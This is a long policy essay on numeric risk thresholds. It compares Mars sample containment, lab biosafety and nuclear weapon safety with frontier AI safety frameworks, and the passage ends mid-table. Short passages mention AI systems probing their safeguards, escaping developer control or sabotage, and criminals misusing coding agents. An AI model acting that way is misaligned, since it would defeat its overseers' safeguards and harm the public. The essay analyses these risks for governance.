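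Benjamin and colleagues want designers to leave a margin for dangers that nobody has identified or fully understood. If the target is a risk of one in a million and the margin is a factor of ten, the calculated risk must be no higher than one in 10 million. But the evidence for how large the margin should be comes from programmes that had accidents and continued. For the rockets and the Shuttle, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers found and removed faults. A developer of superhuman AI would need to know the right margin before it had any such record.

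## Targets for Mars samples, virus laboratories and nuclear weapons

Accidents let people check the estimates for reactors and the Space Shuttle, but some dangers have no such record. Nobody has found a Martian organism on Earth, no flu virus that researchers made more contagious has started a pandemic, and no accident has set off a nuclear explosion. Regulators and scientists have still published limits or estimates for all three. These cases resemble superhuman AI more than reactors do, because nobody can wait for enough failures to measure a rate.

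### A limit on material from Mars

If Mars has microbes, a spacecraft that brings back rock could bring some of them too. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, but sets no numeric limit. In June 1999 NASA's planetary protection officer drafted a requirement that the total mean probability of releasing unsterilised Martian material into the biosphere be below one in a million (Braun, Killough and colleagues, 2000, *A Reliable Earth Return System for Safe Recovery of Mars Samples*).

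The European Space Agency (ESA) asked for a review in 2011. In the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), a group of 12 experts kept the figure but changed what counted as a release. The earlier limit applied to particles at least 0.2 micrometres across, about the size of the smallest free-living cells known at the time. Biologists had since found smaller ones, and the group also wanted to cover viruses, so it lowered the size to 0.01 micrometres, which made the limit much stricter.

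The group traced the one-in-a-million figure to the history Kelly had described, in which a figure for negligible cancer risk spread from one agency to another. It thought a justification was almost impossible to find. The closest parallel was medical sterilisation, where the chance that a microbe survives on an instrument must be below one in a million. US health officials call their choice of that figure "strictly arbitrary". The people who drafted the Mars limit did have practical reasons for it, because the public and governments already accepted the number and it was strict enough to show early on what a safe mission would involve and cost.

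The limit covers only one step on the way to a disaster. The sample would also have to contain an organism that could survive on Earth, reproduce, spread and do harm. Before the Trinity test, physicists could at least calculate whether the air would burn, but nobody can calculate what an unknown organism would do. The experts agreed that serious harm was unlikely, and were clear that this was a shared belief with no frequency behind it. So they limited the step that engineers can calculate. If h is the chance that a release leads to disaster, the overall risk is at most

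h × 1/1,000,000

which can't exceed one in a million even if h is 1. For this reason the group described the limit as a reduction factor applied to an unknown risk, and denied that it was a level of acceptable risk.

A target for AI could work the same way. A regulator who can't estimate how much damage a misaligned system would do could still limit the chance that it gets past its safeguards. But this only helps if people can calculate that chance, which is harder for an AI system that might look for weak points in its safeguards than for a rock in a container.

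The group also chose a version of the precautionary principle that requires the best technology available at reasonable cost, with the one-in-a-million limit as a minimum standard. If existing technology can't meet that limit, engineers have to develop something better. The strictest version of the principle would forbid the mission unless its planners showed that it carried no appreciable risk, which nobody could do.

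A second review in 2025 kept the limit, which Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, calls "a practical convention". ESA's version covers the first 100 years after the samples leave Mars. The reviewers thought the planned samples less dangerous than material from deeper underground but didn't loosen the requirement. They would want an immediate re-evaluation if scientists confirmed a sign of life on Mars before the samples came back. They also recommended research on whether the public had become less tolerant of such risks after recent pandemics.

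### Showing that the capsule is safe enough

The limit clearly affected the design. Mitcheltree, Hughes and colleagues, in *Earth Entry Vehicle for Mars Sample Return*, describe a capsule that lands without a parachute, because a parachute can fail. It also has no thrusters or other active systems. The capsule would spin for stability, its shape would right it if it tumbled, and several different layers of containment would reduce the chance of one cause breaching them all. Braun and colleagues used probabilistic risk assessment to find the remaining weak points, such as the heat shield and the impact with the ground. They estimated that a single test flight of a full-scale capsule could address over half of the total containment risk.

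Proving that the capsule met the limit was harder. The European Science Foundation group thought that sensors were often too unreliable to confirm that a spacecraft's surfaces were sterile to the required standard. It recommended indirect evidence, such as evidence that re-entry heat sterilises the outside. For the sample container, it proposed combining the chance that a seal fails with the chance that a leak detector misses the failure. If each were one in 1,000 and they were independent, the combined chance would be one in a million. Because this calculation assumes independence, the earlier problem of shared causes applies here too.

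In *A Case Study on Quantifying Reliability under Extreme Risk Constraints in Space Missions* (2024), Sanderson, Braverman and colleagues tested whether one part of the case could reach the target. The capsule lands without a parachute, and they counted a landing as a failure if the sample container's peak acceleration exceeded 3,000 times Earth's gravity. Engineers had run 25 detailed computer simulations of the impact, varying 15 properties of the capsule's materials, but had only 3 to 12 laboratory measurements of each property.

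The simulated peaks ranged from 2,474 to 2,749 times Earth's gravity, all below the failure level. Treated as 25 independent trials without a failure, they would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 9. To estimate probabilities near one in a million, Sanderson and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the simulations and extrapolated from it. With the model's settings fixed at their best estimates, both the median and the mean failure probability exceeded the target. When they gave the settings a range of values, the median fell to 0.13 in a million and the mean to 1.16 in a million.

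The capsule therefore passes on the median and narrowly fails on the mean, the measure that NASA's 1999 draft used. More worryingly, the estimate improved because of the researchers' prior for those settings, not from any new information about the capsule. They chose the prior by checking how well the model predicted simulations it hadn't seen, but its predictions were only weakly correlated with the real results. They concluded only that meeting the target for this component "may be conceivable", and asked the engineers for more simulations, including ones that came closer to failure.

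NASA has since made the number optional. Under its 2022 standard, a mission may show that the chance of a release is below one in a million for each phase, or make its case in other ways. Because the threshold applies to each phase, a mission with five phases could meet it in every phase and still have a total risk close to five in a million.

Clement (2025), in *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance*, explains that the mission's planners found they couldn't apply a probabilistic standard with high certainty to every phase. They planned an assurance case instead, which is a structured argument that supports a series of claims with evidence. Where they could rely on calculation alone, as with stray dust on the spacecraft, they would aim for a probability of about one in 100 million to leave a large margin for error. Where they relied on physical containers, they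 would use standard engineering to show that the containers could survive landings so extreme that their probability was around one in a million. For anything that could meet neither standard, they would use the best available technology. They therefore still used the one-in-a-million figure, but partly to decide which accidents the containers had to survive.

They also planned to get approval before the samples left Mars orbit. Near Earth, the spacecraft would travel at about 12 kilometres a second and have two chances to release the capsule, 1.5 days apart, which is too little time for a formal review.

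None of this has been tested in practice. NASA cancelled its mission to return Mars samples in 2025 after the estimated cost reached $11 billion. A new NASA team will start looking for alternatives in January 2027, and China plans to launch its own mission in 2028 and bring samples back in 2031 (Smith, 2026, *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars*).

### Yes-or-no questions for icy moons

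Planetary protection also aims to stop microbes from Earth from contaminating places such as Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice. Mission planners used to estimate this risk with the Coleman-Sagan formula. According to the National Research Council's *Binary Decision Trees* (2012), the formula multiplies the number of organisms on the spacecraft by the chance that one could grow at the destination, and by a series of factors for the organisms that die on the way. The limit was a one in 10,000 chance of contamination.

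Suppose a spacecraft carries 100,000 organisms, and three factors each reduce the number expected to survive and grow by 1,000 times. The estimated chance that any organism survives and grows is then one in 10,000. If each factor could be ten times higher or lower, the estimate could be anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 10. A planner could therefore make the mission pass or fail by choosing values that nobody has the data to dispute.

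The committee therefore advised against multiplying such factors unless people knew their values and how much they varied, and could show beyond doubt that the factors were completely independent. According to the National Academies summary, the committee replaced the formula with a series of yes-or-no decisions, each about one factor. A planner might first ask whether the destination has liquid water. If it clearly doesn't, the planner can stop there without estimating any other factor.

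The advantage is that one firm answer can settle the question, and nobody can offset a bad factor with an optimistic guess about another. But the method hides some judgments that the formula made explicit. Someone still has to decide how unlikely liquid water must be before the answer counts as no.

NASA's 2022 standard still sets a limit of one in 10,000, covering 1,000 years, for missions that land on icy moons. NASA also used a probabilistic risk assessment for Europa Clipper, which it launched towards Europa in October 2024. *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024) presents a model that includes the dependence between factors, which answers one of the committee's two objections. The other objection was that nobody knew the values, which better mathematics can't supply.

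### The livestock-disease laboratory in Kansas

The experts who reviewed the Mars limit thought a release was most likely to come from human error or a deliberate act after the samples reached a laboratory. They had no mandate to study human factors, and NASA's standard sets no probability for that stage. Analysts did estimate the probability of a release from a laboratory that the US Department of Homeland Security planned to build in Manhattan, Kansas. Its scientists would study foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads quickly among cattle, and Kansas has millions of cattle.

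At Congress's request, the National Research Council reviewed the department's risk assessment. It reported in 2010 that the department's own data implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside during the laboratory's 50-year life, and the reviewers thought the true risk could be higher. An outbreak would cost between $9 billion and $50 billion. The department's new assessment in 2012 put the chance of such an escape at 0.11%.

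The first figure is about 2.4% a year and the second about 1 in 45,000 a year. The case for building in cattle country depended on which was right. At 70%, the expected loss was at least $6.3 billion, about five times what the laboratory eventually cost to build, while at 0.11% it was at most $55 million.

Some of the reduction may have been real, because the department had improved the design between the two estimates. But when the reviewers reported again in 2012, they didn't believe the new figure. They said the department had no support for its very low rates of human error, had underestimated how much virus could escape, and had mishandled the dependence between failures. Each of these mistakes would make the total too low. The government built the laboratory anyway and held its opening ceremony in 2023. The 70% figure had helped to get the design changed, but after the 0.11% figure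 the argument only shifted to how often laboratory staff make mistakes.

### Dangerous flu research

Flu researchers disagreed over the same question. In 2011 two research teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic.

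Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk in two steps. US high-containment laboratories that handled dangerous microbes had recorded four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of how outbreaks begin suggested that one infected worker would start widespread transmission 5% to 60% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

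0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

so each laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Given how many people a pandemic might kill, they calculated an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. With records from another group of laboratories, they got 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

Fouchier (2015) replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that a general record of laboratory infections didn't apply to his laboratory. Staff there worked with the virus in sealed cabinets, wore respirators, had vaccines and antiviral drugs, and would go into quarantine after an accident. Allowing for these precautions, he concluded that less than once in 33 billion years (more than twice the age of the universe) would an infection there spread to others.

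The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, almost entirely because they use different reference classes. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked how often workers in high-containment laboratories become infected, and Fouchier asked how often this would happen if his precautions worked as intended. He had a fair point, since none of the four infections was with flu and his precautions went beyond the usual ones. But extra precautions don't remove the usual ways laboratories fail, such as a worker not noticing an exposure and so never going into quarantine.

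Fouchier's estimate also omits the chance that his own reasoning is mistaken. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is wrong about the precautions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure applies if he is, the risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year, which is 3,300 times his estimate.

If a dozen laboratories did such work for ten years, the chance of a pandemic would be at most about 11%, even at a risk of 0.1% per laboratory per year. A decade without one would therefore be unsurprising under either estimate and would do little to show which is right. Verifying Fouchier's figure by testing would take about 100 billion laboratory-years.

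Neither estimate settled the policy. The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and commissioned a separate risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon's analysts mostly compared the risk of altered viruses with that of ordinary flu strains, because they lacked good data for estimating absolute probabilities. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began to review proposals case by case. The published numbers did make it clear that the two sides disagreed about the rate of human error and the chance that one infection would spread, so anyone who wanted to narrow the gap knew to collect records of laboratory accidents.

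A developer of advanced AI could likewise estimate the chance that its safeguards fail either from incidents across the industry or from how its own safeguards should work, and the two estimates might be just as far apart. The industry's record is the safer starting point unless the developer can show that its own precautions would have stopped those incidents.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the US military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in new weapons. In normal storage and handling, the chance that a faulty component caused a nuclear explosion could be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, it could be no more than one in a million.

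The US acknowledges 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the second limit, the chance of any nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000. The actual weapons were probably not that safe. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through several arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, an engineer at the weapons laboratory Sandia, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

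Nobody could verify the limits by testing, since the second limit would require about three million crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion. *Command and Control* (Schlosser, 2013) reports that Sandia's engineers found they couldn't predict how existing weapons would behave in a fire. Heat could char a circuit board until it conducted electricity, creating connections that a fault tree based on the wiring diagram would have missed.

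The engineers responded with devices whose behaviour they could predict from basic physics. One, called a strong link, keeps electricity away from the detonators unless it receives a particular pattern of pulses, which stray current is extremely unlikely to produce. Another, the weak link, is a part the weapon needs in order to fire, and it fails at a lower temperature than the strong link. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before it breaks the strong link. As with the capsule without a parachute, the designers couldn't show that a complicated system had a tiny probability of failure, so they replaced it with something simple enough to analyse.

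Older weapons lacked these devices, and the 1968 limits gave Sandia's engineers a standard to judge them by. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president at Sandia, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to recommend that the government refit or retire older weapons that aircraft carried on alert. The engineers could make this argument without knowing the real probability, because nobody could defend a claim of one in a million for a bomb that might behave unpredictably in a fire.

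The military was slow to act on the number, though, because refitting was expensive and officials had other priorities. The Pentagon kept one type of older missile on alert bombers until 1990, 22 years after Walske set the limits.

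## What explicit numbers do to decisions

The US limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion helped engineers argue for safer weapons, but the military was slow to act on them. People who want a numeric limit on the risk from AI hope it will do more, by restraining companies that would otherwise release whatever they had built. Koessler and colleagues set out the arguments on both sides and recommend a limited role for numbers.

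### Arguments for and against a limit on risk

A company that watches only for dangerous capabilities may watch for the wrong ones. A risk threshold refers directly to deaths or damage, which are what the public cares about. Measuring different risks in the same unit also helps a company decide where to spend money on safety. Suppose $10 million would lower the yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or the chance of an equally deadly biological attack from 30 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000. The second option prevents ten times as many expected deaths, but a company without comparable figures would have no clear reason to choose it. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company needs only the risk estimates to make this choice, not a threshold.

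If a company has promised to keep its risk below a limit and its estimate is above that limit, it must add safeguards and estimate again. Without a limit, it could release the model anyway. The company can still choose its own safeguards, so regulators don't have to write today's methods into law while the technology is still changing. But regulators have to check each company's estimate, and they may need to produce their own.

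The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Someone also has to decide which harms count, because nobody can foresee every consequence of a general-purpose technology. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, counting harm that malicious users cause but not harm to workers whose jobs AI replaces.

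A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to excuse a high risk estimate, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological weapon, each would judge how much the model helps with a single stage, such as getting the material or releasing it. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but it doesn't correct optimism that all the assessors share. If five assessors each give a probability half as high as it should be, the product of their estimates is 32 times too low.

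The last objection is that choosing a limit involves hard value judgments, including how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the odds are unclear. Regulators have made these judgments very differently. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the highest frequency they accept ranges across industries and countries from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion a year. Koessler and colleagues see the difficulty as a reason to start the discussion early, since companies already make these judgments. If a release raises the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by 0.01%, the company accepts that increase whether or not it has calculated it.

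### Using a risk limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company first sets a limit on risk, then works out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and bases its everyday decisions on those capabilities. American nuclear regulators similarly use their safety goals to decide whether plants in general need new equipment.

Suppose a regulator lets an AI model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. The model's developer builds a risk model, which traces the steps from the AI's abilities to the harm, and assumes that two groups attempt such an attack each year.

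| What the AI can do | Added chance of success per attempt | Added chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|
| Explain textbook biology | 0.01 points | 0.02 points |
| Correct mistakes in laboratory work | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Plan the whole project | 1 point | 2 points |

The company would put its capability threshold at the second level, so an AI that can correct laboratory mistakes would need safeguards that stop at least half of attempts to misuse it. Before a release, the company only has to test whether the AI can correct such mistakes, which is much easier than estimating the chance of an attack.

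The compromise still relies on the unreliable figures. If the true numbers in the first row are ten times higher, models that can only explain textbook biology already exceed the limit, and no capability test would reveal it. But the company gains time, because it can make the estimate before it has a finished model it wants to sell, and outsiders can correct the estimate as evidence arrives.

The limit would only inform decisions, so companies would also weigh expert judgment and established design principles, such as backup systems. If an estimate exceeded the limit, a company could have to carry out more thorough tests or notify its board or the regulator, either of which might have a veto.

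### Showing that a target is missed

An estimate that is too rough to show that a system meets its target may still show that the system misses it. Suppose the target is one in a million and someone estimates the risk at 1%. If the estimate is 1,000 times too high, the true risk is

1% ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 100,000

which is still ten times the target. The system would meet its target only if the estimate were at least 10,000 times too high.

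Showing that a system meets a reliability target is much harder than showing that it misses one. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, a developer whose target is a one-in-a-million chance of failure needs an estimate of one in a billion or lower, and the chance of a mistake in the analysis makes such a low figure hard to trust. A rough estimate can therefore justify holding a system back, but it rarely justifies releasing one.

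Testing has the same asymmetry. If a system fails once in a million trials on average, the chance of seeing a failure in the first 1,000 is only about 1 in 1,000. One early failure is therefore strong evidence against a claimed rate of one in a million, while 1,000 trials without a failure do little to confirm it. Similarly, two losses were enough to discredit the NASA managers' figure for the Space Shuttle, but 135 safe flights could not have confirmed it.

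Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the 1% has no basis, so nobody can claim that it is at most 1,000 times too high. This objection is serious because the limit on the error is also an estimate, and rewording one survey question about extinction from AI changed the public's median answer by a factor of 600,000. If the defence accepted any number, it would also support baseless claims. Someone could announce a 1% chance that a new phone network will kill everyone, and that figure would exceed one in a million by the same margin.

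The defence therefore works only when there is some reason to think the estimate isn't 10,000 times too high. Breaking the estimate into steps can provide that reason. A sceptic who accepts the list of steps has to explain where the factor of 10,000 comes from, for example by arguing that four steps are each ten times less likely than the estimator assumed. Other people can then examine those four claims. Nobody can describe comparable steps from a phone network to extinction, but people can for AI, although they disagree about how likely each step is.

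Sometimes neither side can defend its figures, so nobody has shown whether the system meets the target. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, and it is the same whether the target is one in a million or one in 10,000.

### Eight million expected lives

People can also use numbers to argue for action without knowing how large a risk is. Immediately after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety, and he then set up an institute to get other mathematicians to help. Gowers (2026), a mathematician who agreed to advise the institute, argues in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that the work is worthwhile because, if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average.

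0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million

Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk, but the value of reducing it can be calculated without one. Cutting the probability from 10% to 9.9% saves as many expected lives as cutting it from 1% to 0.9%, so a pessimist and a moderate sceptic can agree on the value of the work.

The calculation assumes, however, that mathematicians can reduce the risk by 0.1%. Gowers doesn't claim that they can, and nobody has measured how much they could. Because the world's population is so large, far smaller guesses also give impressive results. A reduction of one in a million would save 8,200 expected lives.

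The figure also leaves out the possibility of doing harm. Safety research might help companies build powerful systems sooner, which could increase the risk. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected saving falls from 8.2 million lives to 164,000. If the chances were reversed, the project would lead to an expected loss of 164,000 lives. Nobody could detect the difference in probability that determines whether the project is expected to save lives or lose them.

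"0.1%" is ambiguous. Gowers means a tenth of a percentage point, but a reader could take it as a thousandth of the existing risk. If that risk is 1%, the second reading gives only 82,000 lives.

A large total also doesn't show that a project is the best use of people's time. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself thinks something like an international treaty to slow AI development would have a far bigger effect, especially in the short term. Anyone choosing between working on the mathematics and working on a treaty would need estimates for both.

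### What companies' safety frameworks contain

Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk or by other measures, such as a model's capabilities, and most chose capabilities.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They based their 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity, or gave a measurable limit on how often its safeguards against misuse could fail.

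Deep uncertainty may excuse the first omission but not the second. For example, a company could require that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its safeguards succeed. If about 300 attempts in a row failed, that would support the figure for the kinds of attack the testers tried.

The numbers in the frameworks mostly describe capabilities. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is reached when models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. An observer can tell from this when OpenAI would act, but not how dangerous OpenAI thinks such a model would be. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had shown that its capability thresholds and safeguards together kept the risk below a stated level. Companies have therefore adopted the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommended, but not the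 risk thresholds that were meant to inform them.

The scores have limits. They assess what companies wrote rather than what they did, and SaferAI helped to write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42. Companies also lose marks for omitting probabilities that they honestly believe nobody can estimate. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that the industry doesn't yet know how to do the latter well.

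Specific thresholds do make it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. xAI's draft framework included capability thresholds for cyberattacks. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them, and the final framework, published the following month, left them out. The thresholds did not stop the release, but outsiders could see that xAI had dropped them.

Vague limits can also drift when companies measure risk against one another. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company might reduce its required safeguards if a competitor had developed a similarly dangerous model without them, because its own release would then add little risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that these shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be 2.6 times as risky as the starting point. A company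 that compared each model with a fixed limit would notice the increase.

### "Very low" risk

Until 2026, Anthropic's thresholds required particular safeguards once a model reached a given level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains one reason for replacing that policy. Reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Critics worry that risk thresholds would create the same incentive, but Anthropic's experience suggests that capability thresholds create it too.

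Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now begins with recommendations to the whole industry for keeping catastrophic risks "reliably low". Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from its models given their capabilities and safeguards. In October 2025, it tried out the format with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), which rated the chance that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Anthropic later described the risk from its Mythos Preview model as very low but higher than for its previous models.

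Words such as "very low" avoid false precision, and a company that can't tell one in 1,000 from one in a million shouldn't pretend that it can. But "very low" could describe both figures, and only the second would meet a target of one in a million. A reader also can't tell how much higher the later risk was, or how many more increases Anthropic would accept. Broad verbal bands also reduce accuracy, as Friedman and colleagues found with political forecasts. A range such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000" would be just as honest about the uncertainty, and people could compare it with a limit.

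Verbal assessments aren't safe from manipulation either. Companies increasingly use safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that these can become "paper safety", documents used only to approve a decision already made. They object that AI researchers usually write the case after building the system and argue that it is safe because tests found no problem. Aerospace engineers also test their aircraft, but they consider an aircraft safe mainly because of the careful decisions they made while designing it.

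### Severity without likelihood

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to setting criteria for which risks they will accept, and to using those criteria when they decide whether to develop, release or use a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable, based on a model's capabilities and fixed in advance. Each company still chooses how much risk is acceptable.

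The code does not require a probability either. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a company may report a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or it may call a risk "moderate" or combine "unlikely" with "high" impact. Two companies could therefore use the same words to describe accepted risks that differ by a factor of a thousand. The code does require a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after testing, and people who get around the safeguards. Companies often leave this margin out of their frameworks.

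California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they break their own rules. Stelling and colleagues hope this will make companies keep their promises. The law may also discourage companies from setting numeric limits, because a court can judge far more easily whether a company exceeded "1 in 1,000" than whether it failed to keep risk at an "acceptable" level.

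Companies and lawmakers are more willing to put numbers on the severity of harm. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was proposing to the US Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the bill's main provision, which would let the government block a model that could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, and a federal judge would decide each case. The wording on severity resembles California's.

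| Document | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None stated |
| xAI's framework (misuse only) | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage | None stated |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage | None reported |

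The rule's lack of a stated probability matters more than where it sets the limit. TechSpot jokes that a model causing 49 deaths would apparently be no problem, but any limit has cases just below it. Without a probability, a model certain to kill 49 people falls below the limit, while one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing 51 arguably falls above it because it "could" do so, even though it causes about a million times fewer expected deaths. A judge applying such a rule would have to decide how likely the harm must be without a number for guidance.

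Severity thresholds are easier to write into law than probability thresholds. Lawmakers can choose a figure for either, but with a maximum probability someone also has to estimate the actual probability, and the government would need to be able to defend that estimate in court.

### Estimating the risk from misuse

Criminals already misuse AI, so researchers have some data for estimating that risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. Later in 2025, Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

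Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. Few companies' cyber thresholds meet that standard. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, comes closer than most. A model crosses one of Magic's thresholds if it makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break into critical infrastructure. It crosses another if it would give a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but Magic doesn't put a number on that chance.

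Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the risk with Bayesian networks, and use phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, as their example. A simplified version shows how this might work. Suppose 40% of phishing messages are written with AI and 3% of those succeed, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall success rate is

0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%

If a new model raised the share written with AI to 60%, the rate would be

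0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 1% = 2.2%

The same number of messages would produce about 22% more victims. A company that had set a limit of 10% would have to hold the model back or add safeguards. It could also use the calculation to work out what the safeguards had to achieve, which would be either to keep the share of messages written with AI below 49% or to reduce the success rate of those messages to about 2.6%. The company could update the result when it had new data on either figure.

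Other researchers estimate how much AI lowers an attacker's costs at the hardest stages of an attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that companies' tests still often don't directly measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

These methods can support decisions about phishing because a 20% error in an input changes the answer only modestly, and the next month's messages will help to correct it. For loss of control, an error in an input can change the answer substantially, and there is no similar stream of new cases to help correct it.

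### Why companies don't state probabilities

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) rejects the common picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. This is a good reason to distrust a single forecast that ignores what people will do. But it doesn't count against a target, which makes sense only if developers can change the risk. Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which leaves open how small they would need to be before a company went ahead. His first principle for legislation is that companies should have to assess risks.

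*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) gives one reason why safety advocates had long asked for little more than transparency and better data. AI's radical effects had not yet appeared, and nobody knew exactly what form they would take, so it was hard to design the right rules. That reason weakens as the effects appear. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers of the most capable models should have to test for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them and answer to a government agency. The proposal uses numeric thresholds for revenue and spending to decide which developers the rules cover.

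Meta hopes that publishing its approach will encourage research on how to quantify AI's risks and benefits. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned AI "exploratory" and therefore attaches no acceptable-risk criteria to them. Cohere goes further and omits the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, because it says studies of how likely this is to cause harm are still immature.

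Cohere is right that the studies are immature, but that isn't evidence that the risk is small. A company may have good reasons not to state a probability. But if it leaves the risk out of its decisions, it acts as though the probability were zero, which is a more precise estimate than any its critics have offered.

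## Deciding without a single probability

A company that can't defend any one figure for the chance of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to go ahead. Economists, engineers and lawyers have developed ways to make that decision using a range of probabilities, or none at all. These methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same example.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a powerful AI system. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 1, a successful release would mean a gain of 0.01, and holding the system back is worth 0. Experts agree only that the probability of catastrophe, p, lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10. The release is worth about

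0.01 − p

so the developer should go ahead if p is below 1% and hold back if it is above. The experts' range extends well to both sides of that line.

### Turning the range into one number

A developer who takes the midpoint of the range gets about 5% and holds back. One who takes the geometric mean, √(0.000001 × 0.1), gets about 0.03% and releases the system. A third approach is to treat each power of ten in the range as equally likely. The ordinary mean is then

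(0.1 − 0.000001) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.87%

which narrowly favours release. Someone who assumes the worst uses 10% and holds back.

Suppose the developer could delay the release to do more safety work, at a loss of 0.001. The delay would lower the top of the range from 10% to 0.5% and leave the bottom unchanged.

| Figure the developer uses | Risk now | Value of releasing now | Risk after delay | Value of delaying, then releasing | Choice |
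|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.03% | 0.0097 | 0.007% | 0.0089 | Release now |
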